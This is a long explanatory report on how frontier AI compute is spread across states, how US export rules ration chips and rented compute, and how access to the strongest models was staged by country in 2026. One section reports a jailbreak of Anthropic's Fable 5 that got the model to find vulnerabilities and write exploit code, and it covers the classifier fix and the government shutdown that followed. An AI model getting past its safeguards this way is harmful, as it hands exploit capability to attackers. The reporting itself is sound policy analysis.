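# Staggered access to frontier compute among states, and whether a head start lasts

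## What frontier compute is and who has it

Frontier compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised AI chips in large data centres, needed to train or run the most capable AI systems of the day. A few states have most of it, while others get it later, in smaller amounts or on worse terms. This arrangement is called staggered access. It results partly from differences in money, electricity and where the big technology companies are located, but it is also partly deliberate. The United States, whose firms design most of the chips, uses export licences to control who may buy the best ones.

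The United States has far more frontier compute than China, which ranks second in the world. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, at about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Chinese companies that want to train on Blackwell, a recent generation of chips from the American designer Nvidia, have to rent them abroad, often in Southeast Asia, or get them through smugglers. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the China and technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that renting abroad supplied roughly a fifth of all the compute available to China in November 2026. Most states host no public cloud facility with AI chips.

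### What the chips do

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of making or using one is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

To train a model, the developer runs examples through it, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this process an enormous number of times. For a frontier model, this takes thousands of chips, linked closely enough to work together on a single model for weeks or months. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters. The chips process a request and compute the answer piece by piece. One answer takes very little computing compared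 with a training run, but a popular product gives a great many answers, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that replies once.

A state still needs chips after it has trained a model. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists other uses of compute, including research experiments, generating artificial training data, and the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a useful one. A state could have a copy of an excellent model and still lack the compute to run it for more than a few of the people and tasks that would benefit.

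### Counting chips

Governments that want to limit compute need a unit for it. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which weights a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, so the rating is the same. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so without the weighting by bit length, the rating would depend on which number format the seller chose to quote.

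Large TPP figures are easier to understand when converted into chips. At 15,800 TPP per H100, 12 million TPP is about 759 H100s, which fits the figure of roughly 760 that ChinaTalk gives for the limit on rented compute in a US rule of November 2026. An allowance of 790 million TPP is 50,000 H100s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the larger allowance is about 0.3% of the total and the smaller one about 0.004%.

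The "H100-equivalent" in that total is the unit most independent researchers use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that it is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, so one H100-equivalent is normally about 15,800 TPP. Both units count only peak arithmetic. A cluster's actual performance, especially in inference, also depends on how much data its chips can hold, how fast they can fetch that data and exchange it with each other, and how good the software is. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two states with equal TPP could therefore differ a good deal in how many agents they can run.

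### Where the chips are

In the newest estimate of the world distribution, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic chip production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18% or so. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, reports the yearly figures behind the total: a US share of 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures are second-hand but consistent with the overall number, and if they are right, the concentration is increasing.

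An older estimate, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, still circulates widely. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI dates it to May 2025. It added up the performance of large clusters that researchers had identified, whereas the newer estimate tracks the chips themselves, so the difference between the two doesn't show that China's share fell by a third. The older estimate omits any cluster that nobody outside China has noticed, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same cluster data, warns readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

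Electrical power is a third measure of compute. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that AI-oriented data centres worldwide had 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, of which the United States had 9.2, or 67%. Under announced plans, the United States would have 73% in 2030, compared with about 5% (2.5 gigawatts) for China and 1.4 gigawatts for the United Kingdom. The projection for China deserves little weight because it is based on publicly disclosed plans, and China discloses few.

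*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), however, cites a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, that puts China ahead, with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity to the United States' 31%. This is hard to reconcile with the trade records. The Epoch figures that Banyan Hill reports give China only 18% of chips, even when slow and fast chips count equally. Smuggled and unrecorded chips would raise China's share, but there would have to be several times as many as current estimates suggest for China to lead.

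Most AI compute is also very new. Stanford HAI finds that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the AI compute that exists at the end of a year was added during that year. A state that gets each generation of chips a year late is therefore missing most of the world's capacity at any given moment, even if no one ultimately refuses it any chips.

### Compute North, South and Desert

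Shares of the world total are little use for comparing the 150 or so states whose share rounds to zero. The usual reference for these states is a classification that Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins published in 2024. They took a census of public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies such as Amazon or Alibaba rent out computing, and recorded which regions offered GPUs and of what kind. They called countries whose regions have chips suited to training models the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and those with no GPUs for rent on their territory the "Compute Desert".

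*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that only 39 countries hosted a public cloud region, and only 30 of those hosted one with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Some later writers blur the categories, as when Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, describe the Compute South as the countries that must rent from the North. But the census recorded the hardware located in each country, and a company in the Compute Desert can rent as easily as one in the South if a provider will serve it.

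Counting GPU regions makes computing power look much more evenly spread across the world than it is, because a region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The United States and China together have just under half of the GPU regions but, by Epoch's figures, more than four-fifths of the computing power.

The census also covers only the public cloud. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) separately lists scientific supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI and other research machines in Britain, and private company clusters, such as those run by Naver and Samsung in South Korea. A government could call on such machines in an emergency more easily than on a foreign company's cloud. Even a cloud region on a country's soil may belong to a foreign firm. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*,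 notes that judging sovereignty by the location of data can overstate a state's control, because control also depends on who owns and supplies the equipment.

### Owning, renting and using

A state, or a company in it, can benefit from frontier compute by owning chips, renting time on someone else's, or using a model that someone else has trained. Different parties control each of these kinds of access, so a government that wants to stagger access has to decide which of them to stagger.

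Owning compute gives the most freedom. With the hardware now in general use, nobody else can switch off a chip that is already in the owner's building, though the owner still depends on others for the next generation. A few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as IAPS points out. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments can each obstruct this supply chain, and so far the United States has used that power most. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

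According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. They rent them, and they can rent across borders. The cloud company decides whom to serve, but the government where it is headquartered and the government where the data centre stands both have some leverage over it. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) records these two links, headquarters and physical location, separately for 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain while Switzerland hosts one, whereas Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to establish that the government is in control.

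Southeast Asia is the clearest case of hosting without much control. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. A good part of that capacity serves Chinese customers, though nobody knows exactly how much. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's compute. Its estimate was two-fifths on 17 November and a fifth a week later, after it built a new model. The November rule makes this kind of renting subject to American licences too, through the chips that the foreign data centre needs to buy.

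Using a finished model takes the least equipment and gives the least control. The developer usually runs the model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, so the user needs no AI chips, but the developer or its government can cut off access at any time. Finished models also come from few suppliers. Irwin and colleagues list the main ones as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, with Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates in a second tier.

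Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are the exception, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Smaller versions run on conventional servers, so Gomes regards them as one of the main ways for countries without GPUs to have their own AI capacity. He also cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. But he does not think this closes the divide, because a country that can run other people's models cheaply still cannot train one to fit its own language and institutions. If it uses those models through a foreign company's servers, it depends on a platform instead of on hardware.

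### What a head start is, and what people disagree about

Three terms for being ahead are easy to run together. A head start is a length of time: the time by which one state has a capability before another does. If an American company has a model that can do a certain kind of engineering work in March, and a Chinese company has an equal one in November, the American head start is eight months. A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from having been first. American firms might win customers in those eight months who stay with them after November, or they might win none, and then the head start has passed without leaving anything behind. A decisive strategic advantage is a different order of thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, which would mean that in those eight months the leader could put itself beyond the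 reach of every rival, nuclear powers included. (RAND, an American research institute, has a narrower term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.)

Several disputed steps separate holding 72% of the world's chips from having power over other states, and most disagreements about compute policy concern one of these steps. The first is whether more chips produce better models. IAPS points to more than a decade in which performance rose with training compute, while John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argues that scarcity has pushed Chinese companies into methods that use compute very efficiently. If the models do differ, the gap may grow because the leader can use its better AI to build the next one, or it may shrink as others imitate, steal or download what the leader has made. Even a lasting lead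 in AI would not by itself give the leader power over other states, which have armies, markets and raw materials to bargain with.

Those who expect a lead to last and trust the leader will want to keep chips scarce abroad. Those who expect it to fade will think restricting sales loses revenue and makes customers resentful, and may prefer to sell widely while the lead lasts. Those who expect it to last but do not trust the leader tend to want either shared access or an agreement that no state should get decisively ahead.

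Nearly all of these policies depend on knowing who is using how many chips, and it is not clear that anyone can find this out. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated China's compute in two independent ways, from the supply of chips and from the compute that Chinese models require. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude.

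## How the United States rations chips and rented computing by country

Factories in Taiwan make most of the best AI chips, and many of these chips go to data centres in third countries without entering the United States. American export rules still apply to them, and since 2025 the US government has tried several ways of using those rules to control how many each country gets. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide quota system that never came into use. The Trump administration then made separate arrangements with individual governments and companies, and in November 2026 it added a general rule that covers rented computing as well as chips.

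### Why American rules apply abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users inside a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Chip designers depend on American design software and TSMC depends on American machines, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip. A chip also stays under American rules after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). BIS can put a foreign company that breaks the rules on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American goods.

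BIS sorts countries into groups, of which A:5 gets the most favourable treatment. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. They also depend on where a company has its headquarters. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) dates this to October 2023, when BIS barred unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. A Beijing company therefore can't avoid the controls by having chips delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore.

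BIS reviews some licence applications with a presumption of approval, some case by case, and some with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement can mean anything from a few months of paperwork to an almost certain refusal.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration released its quota system on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by tier. Eighteen destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt. Countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. All other countries were in a middle tier, each with a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. This tier included the Gulf states, but also Israel,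 Singapore, Switzerland and most European Union members, including Poland and Portugal.

The cap was equivalent to 50,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, has a rating of about 36,000 based on Nvidia's published speeds, so a country that bought only B200s could have had about 22,000 of them. If a country put its whole allowance in one cluster and got 40% of the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a plausible figure for a large training run, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. It would take 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the rule began to treat a model as sensitive.

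The cap would also have tightened over time. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Stanford HAI estimates, a country that bought its full allowance on the first day would have had about an eleventh of its original share of the world total two years later. Few of the poorer countries in the middle tier would have come near the limit. The cap was a serious constraint mainly for countries that wanted to become computing hubs, such as the UAE and Malaysia.

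There were two ways around the cap. Companies that met BIS's security requirements could apply to become validated end users, with higher limits. Small orders needed no licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the limit for a small order at more than 24 million TPP, or over 1,500 H100s, so the rule would have had little effect on a university or hospital group.

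The rule also controlled model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the licence requirement covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models. Without a control like this, a Chinese company could have trained a model on rented chips abroad and sent the weights home.

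The United States never enforced any of this. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 12 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, but no country ever bought chips under the cap. The figure of 790 million TPP is therefore evidence of what the Biden administration thought a middle-tier country should have, not of how well a quota works.

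### Chips for China

Policy on direct sales to China has changed more often. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, to fit under the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip is rated at about 2,400 TPP, 15% of the H100's rating, but it reads data from memory slightly faster, so it is much more useful for running models than for training them. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. That month the US government told Nvidia that further sales would need a licence. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

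H20 sales did not recover even though the United States had permitted them. Chinese authorities were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The November 2026 rule has the same kind of review. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) gives its limits as under 21,000 TPP and under 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 meets both, at about 15,800 TPP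 and 4,800 gigabytes a second. Applications for chips that don't, such as the B200, still face a presumption of denial.

The January terms in the Federal Register (2026) give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The exporter must show that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from chips for the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers take 300,000 H200s, China and Macau can receive up to 150,000. But American customers are moving on to newer chips, and once they stop buying H200s, the Chinese allowance will stop growing too, however many licences BIS is willing to grant. Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers to avoid passing computing power to anyone BIS would have refused.

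These terms set a maximum, and actual deliveries could be far below it, as they were for the H20. The National Law Review reports that as demand for the best chips fell inside China, it rose in the neighbouring countries that rent computing to Chinese companies.

### Separate terms for the Gulf

The day after announcing the end of the quota system, Trump began a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE that produced a series of chip deals. According to Just Security, many of the terms remained undisclosed and possibly undecided. The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell chip (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Even at the B200's lower rating, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP. That is over one and a half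 times what the 2025 rule would have allowed each company's whole country, unless the company had won approved status under that rule.

Deliveries again lagged well behind permissions. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that promised exports to the UAE had stalled before the administration changed the rules in July 2026. The change moved the UAE into the favoured group A:5. It also named parties in the UAE that may receive certain advanced chips without a licence, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

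Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the UAE's new status widens access to licence exceptions for many goods, but that advanced computing has a separate carve-out. Only recipients on the approved list can receive it without a licence, so BIS is in effect choosing companies, with the country's status as a background condition. Some newspapers wrongly took the new status to mean that the UAE could now buy AI chips freely.

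Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade. It remains in group D:4, whose members need a licence but have a presumption of approval.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, it was unclear whether a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip was allowed to rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. That changed with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November and that took effect when it was published on 19 November.

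The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the supplier must assume that a licence is needed unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping.

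A licence may also be needed after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and two years later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the control also applies where the data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. A cloud company may therefore have to ask what its customers do for their own clients.

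The threshold, about 760 H100s or 333 B200s, is low for training. On the same assumptions as before, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They would still be enough for useful research, training small models, or running a finished model for paying customers.

An operator can't get under the threshold by splitting one large cluster between buildings, because sites count together as "linked data centres" if networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add up the computing it provides to separate restricted customers. If not, a data centre with ten unrelated Chinese tenants could serve them about 7,600 H100s without a licence. A Chinese company might also rent a little under the limit at each of many unconnected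 sites. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, but it could work well for inference, where each site can answer requests on its own.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for online shops and social media. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new text, images or code. Katten warns that the rule's introduction conflicts with its operative text by suggesting that even recommender services would need a licence after 90 days.

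### Existing contracts and doubtful legal ground

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and a pending application does not count. BIS threatens those that continue without one with "future export restrictions", which might prevent them from getting more chips. It will review applications case by case, which Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reads as a sign that BIS is open to granting them, though nobody outside the government knows the criteria.

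On paper, this makes renting easier than buying. A Chinese company that wants to own B200s faces a presumption of denial, while a foreign data centre that wants to rent the same chips to that company gets a case-by-case review. The difference may be small in practice, because BIS reads the older 2023 control very broadly. It treats a data centre's purchase of chips as being "for" a Chinese company whenever that company uses more than half of the centre's computing. A Chinese company renting that much would then be in much the same position as a buyer.

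BIS also maintains that the 2023 control has always had this meaning, and it encourages companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale questions more broadly whether BIS has the authority to license the sale of computing capacity at all. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court could infer from that support that BIS did not already have the power. Until a court rules that way, cloud companies that buy American chips have strong reasons to comply, since they will want to buy more.

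### Five more countries that need licences

The November rule also extends ordinary licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will reach restricted users. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries to which advanced chips now need an export licence whatever their use, up from about 40. BIS will review applications for the five case by case and consider how well each government runs its own export controls and cooperates with American enforcement. It can add countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status.

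Malaysia thus faces stricter terms than Saudi Arabia, which has the presumption of approval. Within the five countries, buyers with American headquarters or an American parent need no licence as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia faster than a Malaysian company can, although it would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. This advantage may not last, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent remarks by the president about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad.

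The rule keeps the July terms for the UAE. Most transfers need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but no licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on the approved list.

Besides renting or buying advanced computing, a company can design its own chip and pay a foundry such as TSMC to make it. The rule restricts this option for designers, in China and elsewhere, that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), even designers in Israel, a close American partner, cannot qualify as authorised, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

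Finally, the rule removes the 2025 quota system from the regulations, including the country tiers, the small-order exemption and the control on model weights. It keeps the foreign direct product rule and a general programme for approved end users. Countries such as Poland and Portugal, which the 2025 rule would have capped, now face neither a cap nor a licence requirement for ordinary use. On 1 December, Holland & Knight and Jones Day still described the rule as BIS had published it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

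### Where access is late and where it is refused

A cap, a licence requirement and a chip shortage can each leave a country with less compute this year, but their later effects differ. In the Gulf deals, six months passed between the announcements of May 2025 and the first large approvals, and another eight passed before named buyers in the UAE could buy without a licence. At the growth rate given by Stanford HAI, the world's AI capacity roughly quadrupled over those fourteen months.

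The limit of 21,000 TPP for China is harder to classify as a delay or a refusal. The H200 began shipping in 2024 and became eligible for case-by-case review in January 2026, which looks like a delay of nearly two years. If Washington raises the limit with each new generation, China will always be able to apply for chips that are about a generation old. If the limit stays where it is, the delay will become a refusal without an announcement, because a growing share of new chips will exceed it.

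| Who wants the compute | Under the 2025 rule, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 | Delay or refusal now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally (Japan) | No cap | No cap or licence for ordinary use; a licence for data centres that rent more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies | Delay from supply |
| Licensed country (Malaysia) | 790 million TPP through 2027 (about 50,000 H100s); small orders exempt; higher limits for approved companies | No fixed cap; case-by-case licences; American-owned buyers exempt if the supplier reports monthly | Delay from licensing and supply; refusal possible |
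| China, buying chips | Presumption of denial for the H100 and better | Case-by-case licences under 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s, with a volume limit tied to American sales; presumption of denial above | Delay from licensing, the volume limit and supply for older chips; refusal for the newest |
| China, renting abroad | Legal position unsettled; control on exporting the weights of the largest closed models | No licence up to 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) per data centre or linked group; case by case above | Delay from licensing; refusal possible |

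## How access to the strongest models was staged in 2026

A developer can cut off users of its model within hours, much faster than chip controls take effect. In 2026 American developers and the US government both began deciding which organisations could use the strongest models and in what order, mainly because these models had become very good at finding flaws in software. An organisation with such a model can fix its own systems before anyone else knows of the flaws, or break into systems that others have not yet fixed.

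### Mythos Preview and its first partners

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners that were given access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and said the aim was to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

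Most of the first organizations to get access were American. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, lists US government agencies, companies and several banks. It also lists one foreign public body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government.

Other governments had to prepare for the model without having it. In April India's finance minister told the country's banks to take pre-emptive steps against it. On 22 May Japan's financial regulator urged institutions to plan short-term countermeasures, including the option of suspending their systems. Japan then got access, partly through the US government. According to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised it during a visit that ended on 13 May. On 3 June Japan announced that its government and some banks had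 the model, as Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reports. Japan's major banks already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which supposedly had similar abilities.

The European Union took longer. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic made the offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at a meeting on 29 May with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. According to heise online, the two sides also had to settle how much access the American company would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. OpenAI had meanwhile approached the Commission, and IAPP reports that it was also contacting member states.

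On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before using the model, so months could pass between the announcement of access and actual use.

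### The order of 12 June

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order said that nothing in it created a mandatory licensing regime.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

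At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

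The order was much cruder than the chip rules, since it treated a British official and a Chinese engineer alike. Export law had previously governed transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended the law to merely using a model, and that this raises legal questions about how far the government's power goes.

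The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the order did not stop foreigners from getting what this jailbreak exposed, because they could get it from other models. But the company ran these tests itself, and they do not rule out a different jailbreak that would expose more.

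The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reports a different account from the government's side. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as the jailbreak was fixed. Anthropic said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. The government has published much less about the dispute than Anthropic has, so it is hard to tell whether the company was slow to cooperate.

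On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). DW reported that these were more than 100 companies and institutions, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

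When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for the American organisations, foreign partners still had to wait, and Anthropic was "coordinating" with the government about them. Under the conditions Lutnick attached to lifting the order, Anthropic had to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so. Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

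### Approval customer by customer

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol under similar limits on 26 June, although no export order applied to it. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that, at the administration's request, the company restricted the model to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks and said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

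Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also argued that withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and were pressing for a fixed procedure. A fixed procedure would need an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is, and none existed. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

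Foreign critics worried more about dependence than about procedure. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the June order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this leverage. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so he had an interest in making that argument. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

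Some customers switched during the shutdown. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that the start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. But Anthropic's other models stayed online and the Chinese models were cheaper, so the shutdown may not have been the main reason for the switch.

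In September, when the US government asked developers to hold back models from Britain, it gave a second reason for going first. A senior official said that Washington wanted to review new models and make sure that US systems were secure before partners got them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This explains why access was staged by country better than the jailbreak does. A faulty safeguard is as dangerous when an American criminal exploits it as when a foreign one does, but if the US wants to repair its own systems first, it has a reason to make even allies wait. That reason lasts only until the repairs are done, and the official gave no timeframe.

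### From September to November

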